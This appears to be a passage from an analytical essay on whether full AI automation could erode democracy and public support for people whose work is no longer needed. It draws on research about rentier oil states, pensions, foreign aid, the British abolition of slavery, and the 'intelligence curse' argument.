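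Boix thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries, partly because governments that ignore voters' problems lose elections. Elections stop correcting such neglect if the rich can buy influence over politicians. In the United States, the richest 0.01 per cent of households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. He also expects firms that employ few people to resist broad spending on education. Voters without good jobs may then demand cash instead, so the rich and the poor would no longer want the same public services.

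He is more worried about poorer countries. Many have industrialised by offering cheap labour, which robots could make worthless. Companies might then move production back to the countries where most of their customers live, leaving poorer countries with less growth and fewer resources to deal with unemployment.

Mobile wealth makes the rich more willing to accept democracy because voters can't tax it much. That was tolerable when most people lived on wages, but people who depended on taxing machines might get very little money whichever government they elected. Von Knebel, by contrast, suspects that AI wealth may not be very mobile, if data and computing power resemble oil. A company can send software abroad in minutes, but not a data centre or its power station. Voters could tax immobile wealth more easily, which would give its owners more reason to oppose democracy.

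### Democracy between industrialisation and full automation

Garfinkel combines several of these mechanisms, drawing mainly on Acemoglu and Robinson's later work. He suggests that democracy may suit only the period between industrialisation and full automation:

| | Farming societies | Industrial societies | After full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite wealth | Land, which is easy to divide | Factories, which are hard to divide and can be built elsewhere | Investments, which are easier to redistribute without disrupting production |
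| Value to elites of educating people | Low | High | Almost none |
| Ordinary people's power | Scattered villagers find it hard to organise | Urban crowds, strikes and mass armies | Strikes are useless, and machines may suppress protests |

In the first and last columns, elites have a lot to lose from democracy and little to fear from refusing it. In the middle column, they have less to lose and more to fear. Garfinkel thinks demands for redistribution could be especially strong after full automation, because many people might live on state payments while others live on investments, and nobody could claim to have earned their wealth by working.

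He admits that his account leaves out culture and can't explain many historical cases. India held its first general election under universal suffrage in 1951–52, when most of its people were farmers. The early democracies that Stasavage describes also existed long before industry. So democracy can exist outside the middle column, although it was much rarer there. The last column is a prediction that no society has yet tested directly.

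Garfinkel's argument is also mainly about why elites would agree to introduce democracy. A country that already has elections is in a different position, because somebody would have to abolish them. If this would cost the elite an extra amount *C*, for example because officials might refuse to cooperate or the plotters might go to prison, they leave democracy alone when

*D* < *pR* + *S* + *C*

In the automated example, *D* was 20 and the threats from below came to 1.8. Democracy would therefore survive if *C* were above 18.2. The same conditions could stop a dictatorship from becoming a democracy without ending an existing democracy.

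Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that elites can't take votes back, although they recognise that coups happen. They argue that excluding people becomes harder once those people have formed political parties. France was an early exception. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed a year later.

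### Von Knebel's review of why democracy lasts

Von Knebel reviewed research in political science, economics, international relations and security studies. He grouped the theories by whether they explain democracy's rise or its survival, and examined the evidence for each. He then asked whether large-scale automation would strengthen or weaken each cause.

He favours three explanations for democracy's rise: economic development with growing equality, rulers' need for soldiers, and the value of educated workers. To explain its survival, he looks at advantages democracies have had over dictatorships, including an economic one. He cites a 2019 study by Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, which found that becoming a democracy raises GDP per head by about 20 per cent.

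That would offset much of what democracy costs the rich. If their incomes also rose by 20 per cent, they could pay an extra sixth of their income in tax and be no worse off. But some researchers attribute the gain partly to education, so it might shrink if machines did the work that educated people do now. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies generally innovate less than democracies, but other studies found no such link.

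Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, perhaps partly because leaders who answer to voters choose their wars more carefully. That caution would still help them if machines did the fighting. The last advantage von Knebel considers is better information. Democracies hear about problems from many independent sources, while Soviet planners struggled to process enough information to run an economy. He thinks this is the advantage automation is most likely to remove, since AI could help a central government process far more data.

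He describes five ways in which AI could weaken democracy:

1. States may need fewer soldiers and educated workers, and so have less reason to give people votes.
2. Autocrats may become better at processing information and making decisions.
3. AI may give the most power to those with the fewest scruples about using it.
4. Military AI may protect autocrats against coups and make autocracy less costly.
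5. Greater economic inequality may make further democratisation less likely.

Only the first depends directly on people losing their usefulness. The second could help dictatorships compete even if they still needed millions of workers, so democracy might weaken before full automation. The fourth is less certain than it looks, because autonomous weapons might also spread to groups outside the state, a possibility von Knebel considers. Rulers might then have more reason to fear revolt, though everyone else would also be in more danger.

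His method probably makes the outlook seem worse than it is. He concentrated on causes that automation is likely to affect and largely left out others, such as a history of political pluralism or having democratic neighbours. If those matter a great deal, AI could remove every advantage he examined and still leave much of what sustains democracy in place. He also focused on reforms that rulers started or helped along, rather than revolutions, which makes rulers' needs look more important than they would in a history of all democracies. His review identifies plausible ways for democracy to fail, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are.

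## Governments that live on oil revenue

Some oil-exporting governments already get most of their revenue without their people's work, though no government can yet run a country without it. These governments offer the closest existing test of how a government treats people whose taxes it doesn't need.

### How oil money might weaken people's influence

A rentier state is one that gets most of its money from resource revenue rather than from taxes on its people's work. Rent here means income above the cost of production. A barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump and sells for $70 brings in $60 of rent. Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran gave the term its modern meaning. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people do the work that produces it. Diamond and copper exporters can fit this definition, but coffee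 exporters usually don't, because growing coffee takes many workers and the money goes first to private sellers.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, collects the explanations that researchers have offered for why such states tend to stay undemocratic:

- Taxation: people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends it.
- Spending: the government can buy support with jobs and subsidies.
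- Organisation: it can keep business associations and civic groups dependent on its money, so that few independent groups are left to demand rights.
- Repression: it can afford more police and soldiers. The Republic of the Congo used an oil boom in the 1990s to train a special presidential guard.
- Modernisation: an economy can grow on oil without producing many educated, specialised workers, who elsewhere have had the skills and bargaining power to press for democracy.

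The best-known explanation is based on taxation and is often summarized as "no representation without taxation", but specialists disagree about it. Ross cites the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Advanced AI would bring in the money instead. Drago and Laine think AI resembles oil more than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes a lot of capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and they won't need many workers to profit from it.

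| Who invests | In whom | Why it pays now | What Drago and Laine expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Pupils, workers and the unemployed | Productive people pay more tax | AI companies and their business customers pay the tax |
| Employers | Staff | Skilled workers raise profits and can leave for a rival | AI does the work better for less |
| Consumer businesses | Customers | Customers have wages to spend | Customers lose their wages, and firms sell to other firms and to states |

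Drago and Laine accept that most parents would rather their children had a human teacher, but argue that this preference won't keep a school open if the government has no reason to fund it. They also doubt that states would pay everyone an income from taxes on AI, because a state that did so could fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

One suggestion is to watch where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The share of revenue from resources is a poor guide to how people live. Norway and Congo rely on resources to almost the same degree, but Norway has among the highest living standards in the world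 and Congo is among the poorest countries.

The argument about incentives also has a gap. Suppose a school programme costs $500 million and later brings in $600 million in extra tax. A ruler with plenty of oil money would still gain $100 million by building the schools, so if he doesn't build them, he must have some other reason.

The most likely reason is political. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who note that rulers of oil states may not want the social changes that welfare spending can bring. Suppose the schools raise the ruler's chance of losing power by one percentage point. If power is worth $5 billion to him, that risk costs him $50 million, and he still gains from building them. If oil makes power worth $50 billion, the risk costs him $500 million, which is more than he gains from the schools.

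Under full automation, the schools would bring in no extra tax, so the ruler would lose the whole $500 million even if they posed no risk to him. AI could therefore give rulers a stronger reason than oil does to neglect people. This difference also limits what we can learn from oil states, where educating people usually still brings in more money than it costs.

### Whether oil prevents democracy

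Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. On his ten-point scale of democracy, a country whose fuel exports equalled 40 per cent of GDP would score about 1.4 points lower than a similar country with no fuel exports. The exporter would need roughly four and a half times the income to make up the difference. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

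Oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Researchers can control for lasting differences like these by comparing each country only with itself over time. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to reduce democracy. Higher resource income went with less democracy in only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources, and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

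Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. Many oil countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed further and faster. Looking only at oil countries misses the possibility that they might have democratized more quickly without oil.

They also think the theory can't be tested on most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large international companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

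Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. This timing supports rentier theory, because oil seems to have held back democracy only once governments were receiving the money. Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove the connection.

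Oil income has a fairly small effect on democracy. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because the model includes countries that were already democracies, where other studies find that oil has no average effect.

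Smith and Waldner are more sceptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, arguing that any political curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, as did Indonesia, and in some places oil may have helped new democracies last. They also suspect survivorship bias in the Arabian cases. For example, oil could have helped tiny monarchies survive as separate countries when larger neighbours might otherwise have absorbed them. Each would then count as another oil-rich autocracy, even if oil had not made its government less democratic.

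In an earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is compatible with much of what Smith and Waldner say, because the effect could be real but concentrated in one region. Oil has probably helped some autocrats keep power since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies, which is what the exception argument predicts for most rich countries.

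### Oil money that doesn't arrive

A country can hold elections and still waste its oil money. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compares Brazilian municipalities that produce different amounts of oil. The municipalities share national laws and a currency, so the comparison avoids many of the problems of comparing countries.

Municipalities with more oil received more revenue, mainly royalties from the oil company Petrobras, and reported spending more on public services. But surveys and administrative records showed that services, infrastructure, welfare payments and household incomes improved less than the reported spending implied, if they improved at all. Using media and federal police reports, Caselli and Michaels also found in a 2009 working paper that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity by mayors.

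Brazilian voters elect their mayors, so elections alone weren't enough to make the oil money reach people. Voters may not have known how much their town was receiving, and they may watch a mayor less closely when he is spending royalties instead of their taxes. This weakens the hope that democratic governments would automatically share the income from AI.

Resource wealth can also disappoint for reasons other than corruption and neglect. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) discusses Dutch disease, in which a resource boom pushes up the value of a country's currency and makes its other exports too expensive to compete. This can happen even if the country's rulers want to help everyone.

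### Why some autocrats share the money

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocrats can use similar wealth. Eibl and Hertog, as quoted by Drago and Laine, put resource rents in both countries at just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each was then governed by a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

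Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power and would rather keep the money if they can do so safely, but that a serious threat of revolt makes sharing it worthwhile. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on things like housing, jobs and benefits. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of rulers who respond to frequent threats by providing welfare instead of giving people the vote.

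Citizens of the richest Gulf monarchies get free schooling and health care, and often a secure government job, in return for having little political power. Kuwait had the region's most assertive elected parliament until the emir suspended it in 2024.

Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where they build the towers, clean the houses and drive the taxis. Under the sponsorship system common in the region, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer, although some states have loosened the rules. These economies need migrants' work much more than citizens' work, yet migrants have the fewest rights while citizens live well.

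This doesn't fit well with a simple version of premise 2. But these migrants, like the factory workers of nineteenth-century Manchester, are easy to replace, and an employer can send home anyone who complains. The Gulf states now depend much less on their citizens' labour, but a ruler can't replace his citizens so easily, and he still needs at least some of them to be loyal enough to staff his ministries and police and to accept his family's rule.

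Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI. A ruler could use AI to find opponents early and drones to defeat an uprising, then stop sharing the money once he felt safe. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Oman's rulers have kept sharing oil revenue for half a century, but they have never had machines that could replace their police.

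The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a common example of the resource curse but a poor test of this theory. Drago and Laine contrast its $24 trillion of untapped minerals with the 73.5 per cent of its people who lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Minerals still in the ground earn nothing, though, so the government has far less than $24 trillion to share. The World Bank blames the country's poverty on a long history of conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. Congo's mining also still depends on a huge number of people who dig by hand, so the country's poverty can't show what happens when a government no longer needs workers.

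### How far AI resembles oil

Every oil state still needs some workers and soldiers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue, but strikes by oil workers cut off much of it in late 1978, and a few months later his army stopped defending his government. Automated wells and soldiers would have removed both dangers.

Oil also runs out or loses its value, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan promises support for businesses of all sizes, and the government has made it easier for women to work. Drago and Laine expect AI to give rulers no such reason, because they think it won't run out and will keep improving.

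Oil states also need foreign customers, most of whom can pay because they or their own customers earn wages. If every country automated at once, no such customers would be left. Drago and Laine reply that companies, states and rich owners could trade with one another and use almost any amount of production for ambitions such as settling Mars. That seems possible, but every oil state so far has had customers who earn wages.

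Ownership may be the most important difference. In most countries the state owns the oil underground, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. To get revenue from AI, a government would have to tax those companies, and they could move some of their profits abroad. An oilfield can't move, which von Knebel gives as one reason the Gulf states have stayed authoritarian.

Many countries have no leading AI company. If their workers lost their jobs to foreign AI, their governments would lose tax revenue from wages without gaining much from AI. These countries would be worse off than Oman, because even a generous ruler would have little to share. The oil analogy is more useful for the few countries where AI income is likely to be concentrated.

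The United States has leading AI companies, and its elections and courts are much older than its AI industry. China also has leading AI companies, but it is a one-party state. So it is only partly true that the countries leading in AI have institutions strong enough to control the money from it. V-Dem's recent downgrade of the United States suggests that even long-established institutions can weaken.

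### Institutions that came before the money

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, says its officials were competent and mostly honest, its courts worked well, and its press monitored the government. Norway put much of the oil money into a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Holden doubts that poorer countries with weaker institutions could easily do the same.

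Norway is probably the most encouraging case, but its government has always depended on its people. About 70 per cent of state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on wages. Norway's record shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall while most adults work and pay tax.

Botswana had less time to prepare, because prospectors found a huge diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence. In 1995 its mineral exports equalled 35 per cent of GDP, the highest share of any country on Ross's list. Even so, it held regular elections and spent heavily on schools and roads, although inequality remained high. One common explanation is that its chiefs had long been required to consult public assemblies, much as rulers were in the early democracies that Stasavage describes. The same party won every election until 2024, when it lost during a slump in diamond sales and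 handed over power peacefully.

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This agrees with the studies that find no average effect of oil on existing democracies. The reason may be that voters, judges and journalists in these countries can already defend the public's claim to the money when it starts to arrive. But countries that were democratic before they found oil also tended to be richer and better governed, and those advantages may have protected them instead.

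Venezuela shows that an average across countries can hide large losses in some of them. It was a democracy from 1958 until the early twenty-first century, and the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil helped keep it stable. An elected government then dismantled that democracy while oil revenue was high.

Alaska is a smaller but unusually clear example of why timing might matter. In November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, Alaskans voted to put part of the state's oil income into a permanent fund. The state constitution forbids politicians to spend the fund's principal, and they haven't spent it. An ordinary law set up the yearly dividend, which began in 1982 and pays almost every resident the same amount, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The dividend is very popular, but in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut it by about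 half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so.

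## People whose work is not needed

Oil states are unusual, but rich countries in general already support millions of people whose work they don't need. Their governments pay for pensioners, severely disabled people and malaria patients abroad, which would be hard to explain if institutions served only people who were useful to them. One explanation is that voters and officials think people in need should get help. Another is that governments depend on some of these people indirectly. Pensioners vote and have working children, and workers accept paying for pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. A government that needs its workers therefore has a reason to look after the people those workers care about.

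To separate the two explanations, we can look at people who have the same needs but no votes, no taxpaying relatives, and little in common with taxpayers. If the support is mainly moral, we would expect governments to treat these people about as well as anyone else in need.

### Pensioners, disabled people and aid recipients

In the table, the pension figure comes from the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*. The disability figure comes from *Guidance and methodology*, published by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and includes many people with milder conditions. The aid figure is preliminary and comes from OECD (2026).

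| | Recent spending | Early dates | Possible indirect dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pensioners | 8.8 per cent of GDP on average in 32 OECD countries, 2023–24 | Germany 1889, Britain 1908, United States 1935 | They vote, have working children, and were once workers |
| Disabled people and people with health conditions | £77.1 billion in Britain, 2025–26 | US disability insurance 1956, Britain's Attendance Allowance 1971 | Their families vote, and any worker could become disabled |
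| Recipients of foreign aid | $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of donors' national income, 2025 | UN target of 0.7 per cent, 1970 | Donors may want allies, trade or less migration |

Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means that this year's workers pay for this year's pensioners. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) reports 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, and projects 52 by 2050. If everyone in the younger group worked, nobody in the older group did, and the pension were half the average wage, pensions would cost 16.5 per cent of wages today and 26 per cent in 2050. If nobody worked, there would be no wages to tax to pay for pensions.

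The early pension laws also treated pensions partly as a reward for work. Britain's 1908 Act refused a pension to people who had habitually failed to work when they could. So pensioners, whose work the economy no longer needs, differ from people whose work it never needed.

Pensions are becoming somewhat less generous even though pensioners can vote. OECD's *Old-age pensions* describes governments raising retirement ages (Denmark's will reach 70 in 2040) and changing how pensions grow. Slovenia's pensions will gradually follow prices more than wages, which usually rise faster. On average, pension spending is due to rise only to 10 per cent of GDP by 2050, although the number of older people per person of working age will grow by more than half. Spending per older person would therefore fall by more than a quarter relative to output per person of working age, partly because people will retire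 later.

Britain comes close to providing the test described above. It raises the State Pension every year for pensioners at home, but not for more than 400,000 who live in countries such as Canada and Australia. They paid the same contributions and are just as old, so neither need nor past work explains the difference. The reason may be that they have little political influence in Britain. Pensioners who move to the United States have no more influence than those in Canada, but they get the increases because a treaty requires it. A legal commitment can apparently provide some of the protection that a vote does.

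Support for severely disabled people is harder to explain by indirect dependence. Taxpayers may want insurance against an accident or the birth of a disabled child, but they know they weren't born severely disabled themselves. They have hardly any self-interested reason to pay for the care of a disabled adult with no living relatives. Rich countries pay for this care anyway, and moral commitment is the most natural explanation.

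Aid recipients have the fewest connections to the taxpayers who support them. As a share of income, the average OECD country spends more than 30 times as much on public pensions as donors spend on aid, even though aid recipients are usually much poorer than pensioners. Some aid also serves donors' strategic interests. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from EU institutions. The OECD notes that this is more than donor countries gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa.

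Aid had grown through the oil shocks of the 1970s and the 2008 financial crisis, though it weakened in 2011–12. It then fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest drop on record, and American aid fell by 56.9 per cent. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that aid will fall a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, and that aid for malaria control will be up to 59.6 per cent lower than in 2024. Donors chose to make these cuts, since aid would have risen in 2026 if they had kept giving the same share of their income. Their reasons include pressure to spend more on defence and domestic priorities.

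Britain cut support for all three groups at about the same time. In mid-2025 the government reversed most of its cuts to disability benefits and pensioners' winter fuel payments. More than 120 of its own MPs had threatened to vote against the disability cuts. The Independent's *Starmer’s U-turns leave UK economy ‘vulnerable’ warns OBR* reported the official budget watchdog's concern about the cost of the reversals. The government's plan to cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence went ahead.

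This suggests that votes and family ties matter a great deal, but the gap may also have a moral explanation. Many people believe they owe more to fellow citizens than to strangers abroad. If that belief explains the gap, people who lose their jobs to machines would benefit from it, because they would still be fellow citizens.

### Why Britain abolished the slave trade

Enslaved people in the West Indies had no votes in Britain and few relatives there, and British merchants made money from their work. Yet Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, freed most of the enslaved people in its empire under an Act of 1833, and spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. If Britain did act against its economic interests for the benefit of outsiders, this is probably the best-documented case of a state doing so.

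Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once its leading capitalists no longer needed it. He claimed that profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry, but that the sugar colonies declined after American independence. Manufacturers came to want free trade and resented the protected price of West Indian sugar. Williams didn't deny that the abolitionists were sincere, but he thought historians had exaggerated their importance.

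In *Econocide* (1977), the American historian Seymour Drescher replied that slavery was still profitable and growing when Britain acted against it. Drawing on his work and that of others, Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, that British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that both shares were rising. The decline came after abolition, when sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent over 35 years while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

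Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's decline thesis discredited, which is a little too strong. The historian David Beck Ryden has defended a narrower version, based on a glut that lowered sugar prices shortly before 1807. A glut might explain why some planters didn't mind a ban on importing more slaves, but it doesn't explain the sixty years of naval patrols very well. Cutting off foreign planters' supply of slaves would have helped British planters, but by the late 1830s, when Britain began to apply heavy pressure, it would mainly have raised the price of sugar for everyone else in Britain.

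Kaufmann and Pape put the cost of the campaign at about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, along with some 5,000 British lives, most of them lost to disease. It also led to a short war with Brazil and war scares with the United States and Spain. The yearly averages for the separate costs are:

| Cost | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade given up, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
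| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

These add up to 1.95 per cent, not the 1.78 per cent that Kaufmann and Pape state. Either way, most of the cost was business that Britain gave up, which is harder to estimate than government spending because ships and capital that left the slave trade could earn something elsewhere. The cost to the Treasury was about 0.22 per cent of national income, slightly less than rich countries now give in aid. So the campaign was a remarkable sacrifice of trade, but it doesn't show that taxpayers will give a large part of their income to strangers.

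There is also some direct evidence about motives. Parliament debated whether to end the expensive patrols off West Africa. Gwee and Tan analysed the votes and found that ideology was the dominant factor, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). In *Slave Trade on Trial*, the legal scholar Martinez also rejects the idea that the slave trade died out on its own as industry grew, and credits people who were willing to make great sacrifices to end it.

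Defenders of the exception argument can accept all this and reply that the people who campaigned for abolition had leverage. The core of the movement was urban, middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and well over a million signed petitions against slavery in 1833. Most of them couldn't vote, but they paid taxes, did the country's work and could stop buying sugar. Abolition also advanced when a faction in Parliament needed the activists' support and took up their cause in return, which Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". Enslaved people also had some leverage, and a huge revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped persuade Parliament that slavery couldn't last.

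The reply explains how the abolitionists succeeded, but not why they wanted abolition. The British state's dependence on Manchester shopkeepers gave the shopkeepers no reason to give up sugar for the sake of people in Jamaica. They wanted abolition for moral reasons, and their place in the economy gave them a means of pursuing it. Under full automation, people might still have such moral aims but lose this means of pursuing them.

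Even the abolitionists were trying above all to rid English society of corruption, according to Kaufmann and Pape, and the slave trade was one part of it. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never strong enough to make a society accept such sacrifices. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes how many people thought slavery evil but did not feel compelled to act against it. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

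### Needed and badly treated, or neither needed nor protected

In 1834, a year after voting to end slavery, Britain's Parliament passed a new Poor Law. The law was meant to deny help to able-bodied poor people unless they entered a workhouse, where conditions were supposed to be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Families were separated, and in 1845 there was a scandal at Andover, where inmates were so hungry that they gnawed the bones they had to crush for fertiliser. The workhouses were harsh partly because the economy needed able-bodied people's work and reformers wanted to push them into jobs. But many elderly and sick people, whom nobody expected to find work, suffered there too. Until 1918, people who received poor relief generally lost the right to vote.

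Rich democracies have also neglected people they had promised to care for. Willowbrook, a New York State institution for children and adults with intellectual disabilities, had space for about 4,000 residents but held about 6,000 by 1965. Many were left half-dressed in filthy, crowded wards. Conditions began to change after a television report in 1972 shocked the public and parents sued the state. Moral outrage and family ties helped, but for years neither had been enough, because few outsiders saw what was happening.

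In Nazi Germany, officials and doctors murdered more than 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers between January 1940 and August 1941, in a programme now called Aktion T4. They chose victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do, and propaganda emphasized the cost of keeping patients alive. In August 1941 Bishop Clemens August von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon, and Hitler halted the gassings later that month, probably in part because he feared losing public support during the war. Staff kept killing patients by starvation and drugs, and the total killed in Germany and the territories it annexed reached roughly 200,000.

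Pessimists can fairly cite the selection forms, because people were killed for being unable to work. But other industrial countries had no more economic use for severely disabled people than Germany did, and they didn't carry out such a programme. Germany's ideology and dictatorship explain the difference. Moral conviction can also be as dangerous as indifference, since some of the doctors thought they were improving the human race.

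Farmed animals are indispensable to an industry, but they live far worse than pet dogs, most of which do no useful work. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and a typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks. Farmers have a reason to feed it, shelter it and keep it alive until slaughter, but much less reason to care whether it is in pain or can move around, as long as it gains weight. They need the chicken's body but not its cooperation, and it can't strike, emigrate or vote to get better treatment.

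Being useful therefore doesn't guarantee good treatment, and the examples of pensioners and dogs suggest it isn't required either. Farmed animals have still gained a little because people who can vote campaigned for them. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012, though farmers can still use larger cages. As with abolition, the campaigners gained nothing material for themselves, and the change they wanted cost other people fairly little.

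### Competition or ideas

Duvenaud thinks people's usefulness explains the rise of democracy far better than moral progress does. In his summary of their 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin attributes democracy to competitive pressure, not moral enlightenment, because countries that educated and empowered their citizens built better armies and richer economies. Duvenaud gives an example from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the 1700s, armies with muskets began to beat knights and poorly armed peasants, and these armies needed large numbers of educated soldiers. Prussia's elites didn't want a more powerful population, but they had to educate it or lose wars. Duvenaud suggests that the same process could run in reverse.

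Prussia was an early leader in mass education, but from 1849 until 1918 it gave rich men's votes far more weight than poor men's. Competition apparently produced schools there for well over a century without producing equal votes, which fits Paglayan's finding that mass schooling usually came before democracy.

Duvenaud also says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that even the worst governments kill only a small fraction of their people. In Cambodia, which he mentions, about a fifth or more of the population died under the Khmer Rouge, though the regime's economy depended almost entirely on their work in the fields. Being needed did not prevent these deaths or centuries of slavery, so it offers little protection. Still, he may be right that things could get even worse for people who are not needed.

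The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives ideas a larger role. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that modern growth began when educated Europeans came to believe that people could understand nature and use that knowledge to improve everyday life. They exchanged findings by letter across borders. He also credits competition between states, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could often move to another's territory.

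Deirdre McCloskey goes further in *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) and its sequel. She points out that trade, savings, coal and secure property all existed in earlier societies without making ordinary people rich. She argues that north-western Europe was new in respecting ordinary people who traded and invented things, and in giving them the freedom to try. This nearly reverses the exception argument. In her account, people became productive because others had begun to respect them and leave them alone, rather than gaining the state's respect by becoming productive.

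Mokyr and McCloskey mainly explain growth, so their work is only indirect evidence about votes and pensions. Their explanation is also hard to test, since the ideas and the growth appeared in the same places at about the same time. Even if respect for ordinary people came before growth, it may have lasted because it paid. A king who let his subjects invent things got more tax, and his neighbours copied him. Under full automation, respecting ordinary people would no longer bring that reward. Abolition is useful evidence that an idea can last without such a reward, because the British kept to it for sixty years while it cost them money.

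Duvenaud's own account gives ideas some role. He thinks Europeans learned to tolerate one another because their religious wars had been so destructive, and he calls liberalism an amazing but fragile accomplishment. People can remember a lesson like this after the circumstances that led to it have gone, but they can also forget it.

Rivalry between states might keep governments from supporting people whose work is not needed. At a conference Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that arms races limit what governments can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and both keep spending heavily on welfare. Recent cuts to foreign aid give the first argument some support, because governments under pressure to rearm took money from people who couldn't vote against the cuts.

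### If everyone were in the pensioner's position

Under full automation, nearly everyone would need financial support, as pensioners do now, with no working majority to pay for it. Machines would produce the income instead, so the question is how much of it people would receive. Today's spending gives a rough sense of scale. The table shows how large the economy would have to be for a given share of output to provide everyone with today's average income, if the population and the relative prices of necessities stayed the same.

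| Share of output that goes to people | Growth needed | Years at 3 per cent a year | Years at 18 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 per cent, as in foreign aid in 2025 | 385 times | 201 | 36 |
| 1.03 per cent, as in Norway's aid | 97 times | 155 | 28 |
| 8.8 per cent, as in public pensions | 11 times | 82 | 15 |

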